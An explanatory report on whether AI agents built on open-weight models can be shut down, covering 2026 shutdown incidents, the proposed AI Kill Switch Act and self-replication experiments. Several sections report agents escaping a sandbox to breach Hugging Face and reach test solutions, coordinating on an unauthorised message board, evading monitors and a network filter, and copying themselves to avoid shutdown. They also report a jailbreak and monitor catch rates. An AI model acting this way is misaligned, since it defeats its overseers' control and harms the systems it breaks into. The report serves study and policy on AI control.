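# Open-weight AI agents that no authority can shut down

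## What does it mean for an AI agent to be beyond shutdown?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer and the developer's hosting partners control, and everyone else uses it over a network. People now run both kinds as agents, using software that lets the model take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. If an agent built on a closed model misbehaves, the company behind the model can at least try to cut it off. Nobody has that power over every copy of an open-weight model. The worry is that an agent running on such a copy could keep going after everyone entitled to stop it has lost the means to do so. How serious that is depends a good deal on what counts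 as stopping it.

### What people download

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, distinguishes them from a model's other main components, its training data and its code. Many releases that companies advertise as "open" leave out the data and much of the code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source". Meta, for instance, publishes the code for running its Llama models but not the code for training them. These omissions hardly matter for shutdown. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training data, but anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its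 behaviour.

A file of weights on a disk does nothing until someone runs a copy of it, which means loading the file into a computer's memory and starting a program that feeds it inputs and collects its outputs. One download can produce any number of running copies, and shutting them all down does not delete the file.

A running copy of a model only produces outputs. It becomes an agent when someone adds a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, an essay critical of the way AI companies build agents, sums up this arrangement as a loop of "Ask → Act → Report". The harness prompts the model for a next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats until something ends the program. The essay calls it "spectacularly negligent" to put hacking tools into such a loop and leave it running for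 days with no monitoring.

An agent's harness and its model's weights can be on different machines. OpenClaw is a harness that has become the most popular software project on GitHub, according to the essay *Personality Self-Replicators*. A harness like this on a laptop can send requests to a closed model in a data centre. The company that runs the model can then disable the agent by refusing those requests, even if it doesn't know where the laptop is. If the harness switches to a downloaded model, the company can no longer disable the agent this way.

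### Four acts that go by one name

The simplest way to shut down an AI agent is to end its process. Whoever controls the machine can kill the program or unplug the machine. This still works when the model's weights are public. A student whose agent misbehaves on her own workstation can stop it like any other program. But this stops only one copy, and someone has to know which machine it is running on and have access to that machine.

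Cutting off users is a different act. Every request to a closed model passes through servers run by the developer or a partner, so the provider can close one account or withdraw the model from everybody. After an open release, the developer can't do this because people can run the model without its servers. Companies that host open-weight models can still turn away paying customers. This is an obstacle for people without suitable hardware, though they can try another host.

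Recalling the weights would mean deleting every copy of the file. The developer of a closed model can do that, provided nobody has stolen a copy. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. They call the release of open-weight models irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users but does not remove copies that people have stored at home or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. Licences are a weak substitute for this control. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

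The remaining option is to deny loose copies the computing power, money and network access they need. A cloud company can close an account, a bank can freeze one, and a network operator can block traffic. These measures remain possible after an open release because they don't depend on the developer. But they require someone to recognise the agent and many companies in many countries to act together. They also work poorly against an owner with his own hardware, though without network access his agent could affect very little. If agents can move to new machines as defenders clear the old ones, defenders might also have to outpace them. Bengio and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own weights.

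A shutdown authority is a person, company or state with both the right and the practical ability to stop every running copy of a system. An open-weight model has no shutdown authority once its weights are released. The developer can no longer cut off users or recall the weights, and the power to end processes or withhold resources is divided among owners, hosts, banks and governments. A particular agent may still be easy to stop, and most agents running on open-weight models today presumably have an owner who could end them in seconds. A model can therefore be beyond shutdown even when nearly every agent built on it is not, and discussions of the subject easily confuse the two claims.

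### From misuse to loss of control

The debate over who should hold powerful technology is older than the worry about AI agents that no one can shut down. It has mostly been about people, who may abuse the technology if only a few of them hold it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that stronger means of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. He also imagines a centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance, which would remove one of the ordinary restraints on a ruler willing to kill his own subjects. He adds that in many such scenarios the ruler would also have less reason to kill them.

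Wide distribution avoids that problem but creates another. According to Bengio and colleagues, open weights let researchers and firms with little money build on expensive models, adapt them to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own devices. The same access lets a malicious user remove the safeguards, and what people do with a downloaded model is difficult to monitor. The risk grows with the number of people who have the model. Bostrom argues that a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. Suppose each of *N* holders of a dangerous tool independently has a probability *p* of trying. The chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent with a million holders and over 99 per cent with five million. The value of *p* is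 only an illustration, and an attempt may fail.

Concentration invites abuse of power, proliferation invites misuse by many people, and loss of control is a third risk. The term covers situations in which an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues use it more narrowly, for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they report that experts disagree widely on whether such cases are plausible. A single stray agent on a rented server would fall well short of that definition.

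No malicious person needs to be involved. Training can leave a model with a goal that nobody intended. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Users can also cause damage accidentally. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning people weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

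The formula above does not carry over from people to copies of one model, because the copies share the model's flaws, so their failures are not independent. A million copies may all behave well for a year, and then a large fraction of them may fail in the same circumstances.

Punishment loses much of its use as well. The threat of prison deters some people from misusing a tool, but it has no effect on a program. A court can still punish whoever started the agent, and that prospect may make owners more careful beforehand. Once the agent is running without its owner, however, convicting the owner doesn't stop it. The harm continues until somebody finds the machine and ends the process, or cuts off the resources the agent needs to run. The ability to halt a copy therefore matters much more here than in the older debate.

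How hard it is to shut down an agent depends on who runs it. Suppose a man runs one on computers in his own house, it floods a company's staff with threats, and he ignores a court order to stop it. Only he can shut it down, unless the police enter his house. He need not be acting out of malice. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some people may want to free AI systems from restrictions because they have grown attached to them or believe that human control should shrink.

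Suppose an engineer at a small firm starts a test agent on a rented server and then changes jobs, but the rent is still charged to the company card. The firm would stop the agent at once if anyone there remembered it, so an inventory of servers would help more than a new law.

An agent might also have no owner. For example, a man might give an agent access to an online account, which the agent uses to pay for its own server, and then die. Nobody would then direct the agent, and a court could address an order only to the company that rents out the server. That company can end the process if it learns what is running there. If the agent has set up copies with other hosts, each of them would also have to learn what it is running and end the process.

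### The vulnerable-world hypothesis

Bostrom asks a more general question, whether some technology could be so dangerous that the present world order would not survive its discovery. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that draws it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is based on the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could then have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would still have got out.

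The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept individuals reliably enough to prevent even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
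- No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors look after their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He uses "devastation" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

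He regards a general halt to technology as unrealistic and, if it succeeded, as a catastrophe in its own right. He also thinks changing people's motives would achieve little against a danger that a handful of people can cause. His two remedies are preventive policing so effective that states could stop almost any individual from carrying out a gravely illegal act, and global governance strong enough to settle the worst conflicts of interest between states. He claims only that the hypothesis is a reason to build these capacities. He leaves open whether that reason outweighs the danger of tyranny, a question that bears on any later case for central oversight of AI.

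An uncontrolled agent fits his scheme awkwardly. The table sets out his four types of vulnerability.

| Type in Bostrom's scheme | Source of the devastation | Where an uncontrolled agent fits |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | A technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual suffices | An owner who wants destruction launches the agent and will not stop it |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors with incentives to cause enormous harm | A developer launches an unsafe system for fear of losing a race |
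| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many actors, each doing slight damage | Many owners each leave an agent unwatched because watching is a nuisance |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A hidden risk that careful, well-meaning people overlook | An agent escapes control through a flaw that nobody saw |

Type-1's definition requires people with destructive aims, so it doesn't cover an agent that goes astray through a training error, even though the fact that anyone can download the technology makes Type-1 seem a good fit. Counting the agent itself as part of the apocalyptic residual would need a separate argument, because Bostrom infers that this group exists from the diversity of human character, and that inference doesn't apply to software.

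Type-0 comes closer because it requires no ill-intentioned actor, but it does require that the people involved misjudged the harm and would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated properly. Researchers have warned of loss of control for decades, so that condition may not hold. If a developer released a dangerous model because a rival was about to, the case would belong under Type-2a, where Bostrom places a race to build machine superintelligence. Type-2b probably describes forgetful owners best. Bostrom guesses that a private saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into an action whose combined effect is ruinous, and people skip routine monitoring to save less than that. All four types presuppose devastation on the scale he describes, so an agent that nobody can stop but that only sends junk mail falls under none of them.

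Some of Bostrom's remedies also apply better than others to an agent with no owner. To show what thorough preventive policing might look like, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers respond when software flags a suspicious movement. He expects this surveillance to cover the digital world as well, because the authorities would see what people type and what appears on their screens. An agent with no owner runs without anyone typing or looking at a screen, so the monitoring would have to cover computers as well as people. His case for global governance applies more easily, because a copy that defenders have removed everywhere else can keep running in one country if hosting companies there refuse to act.

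## How real is the ability to shut down a closed model?

In principle, the developer of a closed model can end its processes, cut off its users and delete its weights. AI companies used some of these powers in 2026, in one case because a government forced the company to, and the results were uneven. A shutdown has four steps: someone detects a problem, someone decides to stop the system, engineers stop it on every machine involved, and someone verifies that it has stopped. Discussions of a "kill switch" are mostly about the third step, but even a good switch doesn't stop an agent that nobody has noticed.

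### How the US government took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and both were offline by Friday night. They shared one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

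The alarm came from Amazon rather than from Anthropic's own monitoring. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on the Thursday. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

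Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day's events from unnamed sources in the government and close to Anthropic. The table below adds the time Anthropic received the directive, taken from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and notices from two outage-tracking websites, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

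| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and fail |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
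| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud business tells customers that it is revoking access for all users in all regions |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

About four and a half hours passed between the letter and the loss of access. Anthropic probably spent some of that time working out what to do, because the letter did not order it to switch anything off. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the models, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the restriction did not apply. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available. The loss of access also stunted allied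 countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows the department to require a licence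 when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Neither obviously applied to a chatbot. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that letting someone use software over a network is not an export. Congress was considering a separate bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application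 of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, answered at a hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

None of these doubts slowed the shutdown. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied the same evening, after hours of argument failed to change it. Some people read the episode as a warning about state power. That power depended on Anthropic being an American company, with staff and assets within reach of American courts. The same letter to a developer in Shanghai would probably have achieved very little.

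On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. By then Anthropic had trained a new automated filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company could restore the models easily because it had cut off users' access but still had the weights.

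However, the June case was an easy test of shutting down an agent. Fable 5 was answering people's questions, so nobody had to find a stray process or stop an attack in progress. There was also little verification of the shutdown. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that requests to Fable 5 through the web-hosting company Netlify were failing the next morning. This confirms that customers had lost access, but it doesn't show which copies were still running inside Anthropic, where the restriction did not apply to American staff.

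### How OpenAI missed its own agents

A month later OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it could have stopped its agents at any time but didn't know it needed to. It was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, and reached the solutions to the test.

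In *AI is already too powerful*, the Californian congressman Ted Lieu (2026) writes that the model took tens of thousands of actions without malice and "was just trying to finish its homework". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

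Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report and Fortune's coverage, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI had designed the test and was running the agents, so it was about as well placed to notice the attack as any developer could be.

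Once somebody notices, the speed of the shutdown matters. If the agents took at least 20,000 actions in at most three days, they averaged nearly 280 an hour. At that rate, they would have taken more than a thousand actions in the four and a half hours between the June letter and the loss of access. A developer should need far less time to end its own test, since it has no customers to disconnect.

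Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Unless the responders establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity, even if they are still undecided. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about the next attack, because it is the company's own reconstruction of the incident that prompted the redesign, and the next attack may look different.

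A monitor can miss many attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks it had designed for the test, running each one ten times. The system caught eight of them every time and twelve only some of the time, and it never caught the other 20. Because these were not ordinary cases, the result does not show how often ordinary misbehaviour goes unnoticed. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

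Other developers have disclosed cases similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Lieu mentions a similar disclosure by Meta.

### The pauses of August and September

Developers can pause training and evaluations when they choose to. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported that month. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

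OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot on the 20th. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

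These decisions are evidence that a company can stop despite competition, since OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models while its rivals carried on. But OpenAI chose what to pause and when, and it will also judge when it is safe to resume. Most public information about the pauses comes from the companies themselves. A training run is also the easiest thing for a developer to halt, because it takes place on machines the developer controls and isn't serving customers.

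### The AI Kill Switch Act

American law does not require developers to keep a working off switch. On 23 July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to change that. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the press release, presents the bill as a response to both the June directive and the Hugging Face attack. Lieu objects that in June the federal government had to improvise with a trade instrument, which gave it no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide outage.

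The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others over a network, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The revenue test could be hard to apply to new models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would have covered it in June 2026 only if "such technology" means the whole Claude family rather than one model. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to update the definitions every year, could settle this by rule.

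Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order them to use it after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
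- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

An order must be proportionate to the incident. In writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider a graduated scheme that begins with slowing the system down or restricting access and computing power. Further measures include disabling a single capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the government could not shut a system down itself. The company would carry out the order, save the weights and activity records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check by audit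 or inspection, providing the independent verification that was missing in June. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could later go to a federal appeals court.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely meets the revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a penalty of $20 million a day would be ruinous. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for a while if it thought the government was wrong.

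The bill may not have applied to either of the cases behind it. The June directive followed a jailbreak, and the bill's list of covered incidents does not include a user talking a model past its safeguards. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and the bill excludes anything within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. A court might agree with him, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

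The bill also does little about detection, the step that failed in July. It contains no explicit duty to monitor agents. A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but OpenAI was unaware for over a week. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. That objection fits the July case well. He also fears that companies would treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing on safety. This is a guess about how companies would behave, and even the minimum would make a company without a tested off switch safer.

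By late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on the safety of advanced models, though the scope and timing are uncertain with a Republican president.

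The bill's largest omission is open-weight models. Lieu said on 6 August that it would not affect them as currently written, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because once a company has released such a model, people can change whatever they want in it and working with the company no longer helps. He left open whether an alert system might later include them. The bill's text contains no explicit exemption for open-weight models, so a large company that sold access to one from its own servers might have to keep an off switch for that service, but the switch would not affect copies already downloaded. Whether developers may release weights at all is a separate question.

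### What a developer's switch does not reach

If someone stole a closed model and ran it on their own machines, the developer could not shut that copy down, just as it could not shut down an open-weight model running on someone else's machines. The Kill Switch Act would treat a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a reason for an emergency order. That order would bind the company, which could shut down only its own copies.

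Even without a theft, the developer doesn't run every legitimate copy. Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access, as Reuters' wire notice *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* confirms. Amazon had reported the jailbreak, so it was unlikely to object, and it revoked access within hours. A host that disagreed with the decision or operated under another government's laws might take longer.

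Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Shutting down every copy of Mythos 5 would not have removed the package from those systems.

The decision to shut down a model is harder when customers depend on it. The law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* concluded from the events of June that nobody should let critical work depend on a single model. Most of Anthropic's customers could fall back on an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A model that hospitals or power companies had used for two years would be much harder to withdraw, which is evidently why the bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

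The developer also has a reason to wait for better evidence, because it loses money every hour that a popular model is offline and the harm may never occur. This may not be why Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. It had a serious technical case, and Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist, told Axios that the government's response was out of line with Amazon's findings. But a company that is wrong about the danger can make the same objections in equally good faith, and officials will have trouble telling in an afternoon which kind of company they are dealing with.

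The system itself may resist shutdown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supports the bill, notes that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being shut down.

### How large is the gap?

After the June shutdown, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to several other models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the specific ability that alarmed Amazon remained available the whole time Fable 5 was offline. The four House members asked Commerce whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same. Officials may have worried more about what a better jailbreak would unlock, since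 one told Axios that no other model met the standard Mythos had set. Even so, the government could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in an evening and had no comparable way to withdraw Kimi from people who already had a copy.

A shutdown is therefore much easier to carry out for a closed model than for an open-weight one. Amazon, which hosted Fable 5 alongside Anthropic, could act on a single request, and the Kill Switch Act would add inspectors to check the result. Nobody has a list of all the machines running a popular open-weight model, so nobody could confirm that every copy had stopped.

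Closed developers have a much smaller advantage in detection than they should. A closed developer can inspect all the traffic through its own servers, and Anthropic kept customers' data on Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A company that rents out servers for open-weight models can see at most what its own customers are doing, and it often has no reason to look. But OpenAI, with far better access than any such company, took nine days to recognise its own agents.

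During those nine days, agents built on an open-weight model could have done the same things at Hugging Face and would have been no less likely to be caught. The difference would have begun on 20 July, because OpenAI could shut down all its agents once it knew, whereas someone would still have had to find the machines running a downloaded model.

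## Can open-weight models already copy themselves and keep running?

The machines running an agent are harder to find if it can copy itself to new ones. An agent self-replicates when it gets a working copy of its model and harness running on another machine. To do this, it has to gain control of a suitable machine, move the model's weights there and start the model. The copy then has to keep running and be able to repeat the process. In more than one laboratory, open-weight models have broken into machines and set up working copies of themselves, and some of those copies have made further copies. The models were almost always instructed to do this, on machines that researchers had made easy to break into, and nobody was trying to remove the copies.

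An agent is less likely to complete the whole sequence than any single stage. If it passes each of five stages four times out of five, it will get through all five only about a third of the time. This makes the early tests hard to compare, because some measured single stages and others measured the whole sequence.

### RepliBench and the Fudan test

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that measures the skills a model needs to copy itself and keep running. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's computers, setting up copies on new machines and staying there for long periods. An open-weight model doesn't need to get its weights out of a developer's computers, because they are already public.

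AISI tested seven leading models on the tasks. They did well at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to set up copies and keep their access to a machine. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although models were improving rapidly. AISI also warned that a model might pass every individual task and still fail at the full sequence.

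Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the complete sequence except for the break-in. For *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they gave 32 models the same harness and ten attempts each. An attempt succeeded only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered requests. Eleven systems succeeded, including one whose model had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. In a further scenario, some agents copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

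The agents already had access to the target, a sealed-off environment on a server in the same laboratory, so the result is much less alarming than "11 of 32 AI systems can self-replicate" sounds. It was still surprising, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their own models could do only a few of the relevant sub-tasks, and those models ranked well above the ones Fudan tested on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues say the harness is a likely reason and complain that the companies didn't describe theirs in enough detail for anyone to check. The tasks also differed, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. But a poor result with one harness doesn't establish that a model lacks the ability.

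*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the self-replication ability AISI measured in leading models rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their own rules on self-replication. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the thresholds for stronger safeguards. The company demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

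### Palisade's chain of four machines

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, published an experiment in which the agent had to break into a machine before it could copy anything there. The Fudan test did not include this stage.

The researchers wrote the target web applications themselves. Each had one common, easily exploited weakness planted in it and no further defences. In a single prompt, they gave the agent the target and instructed it to break in and install a full copy of the model and its harness. With the open-weight models, the first agent handed the copying to a second one, because a single agent tended to fill its context, the text a model can take into account at once. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

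The table gives results for the first target. Percentages in the middle columns are shares of the runs in which the model did not refuse the task.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took control of target | Copied weights | Working copy | Working copy, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
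| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 100% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 97% | 97% | 81% | 72% |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number before the B in a model's name is its parameter count in billions. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, since anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 per cent in the third round.

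The models failed at different stages. Qwen3.5-122B usually got in but seldom moved its weights, though the copy worked every time it did. Qwen3.6-27B almost always moved its weights once it was in, then failed to start the model in 11 of 27 runs. Many of the failures after the handover came from a full context or a transfer that timed out. A better harness seems likely to fix such problems, and Air and colleagues had not tuned theirs for the task.

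The samples in the table are too small to show that the 27-billion-parameter model replicates better than the one more than four times its size. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from about 22 to 47 per cent for the smaller model and from about 10 to 33 per cent for the larger. The two models also used different harnesses.

Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate was for installing another model, Qwen3.5-122B, on the target. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so the agent could not copy its weights. The copies had Qwen's abilities, and Qwen managed the same job in 19 per cent of runs. Cutting off the agent's access to Opus 4.6 would not have stopped any Qwen copies already in place. The researchers included closed models to estimate what open-weight models might do once they catch up. Under the same conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33 per cent of runs,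 and its predecessors GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did.

In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. Only an agent that installs an open-weight model has this option, which lets a copy start even if its parent goes offline halfway through.

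Replication only becomes hard to contain if copies make further copies. Air and colleagues first tested whether they could by saving the state of a successful copy, restarting it and giving it a new target. Again leaving out refusals, Qwen3.5-122B produced a second-generation copy in 9 per cent of runs and a third-generation copy in 6 per cent. Each round began from a success in the previous one, so the chance of producing all three generations in a row is the product of their three rates, about one in a thousand.

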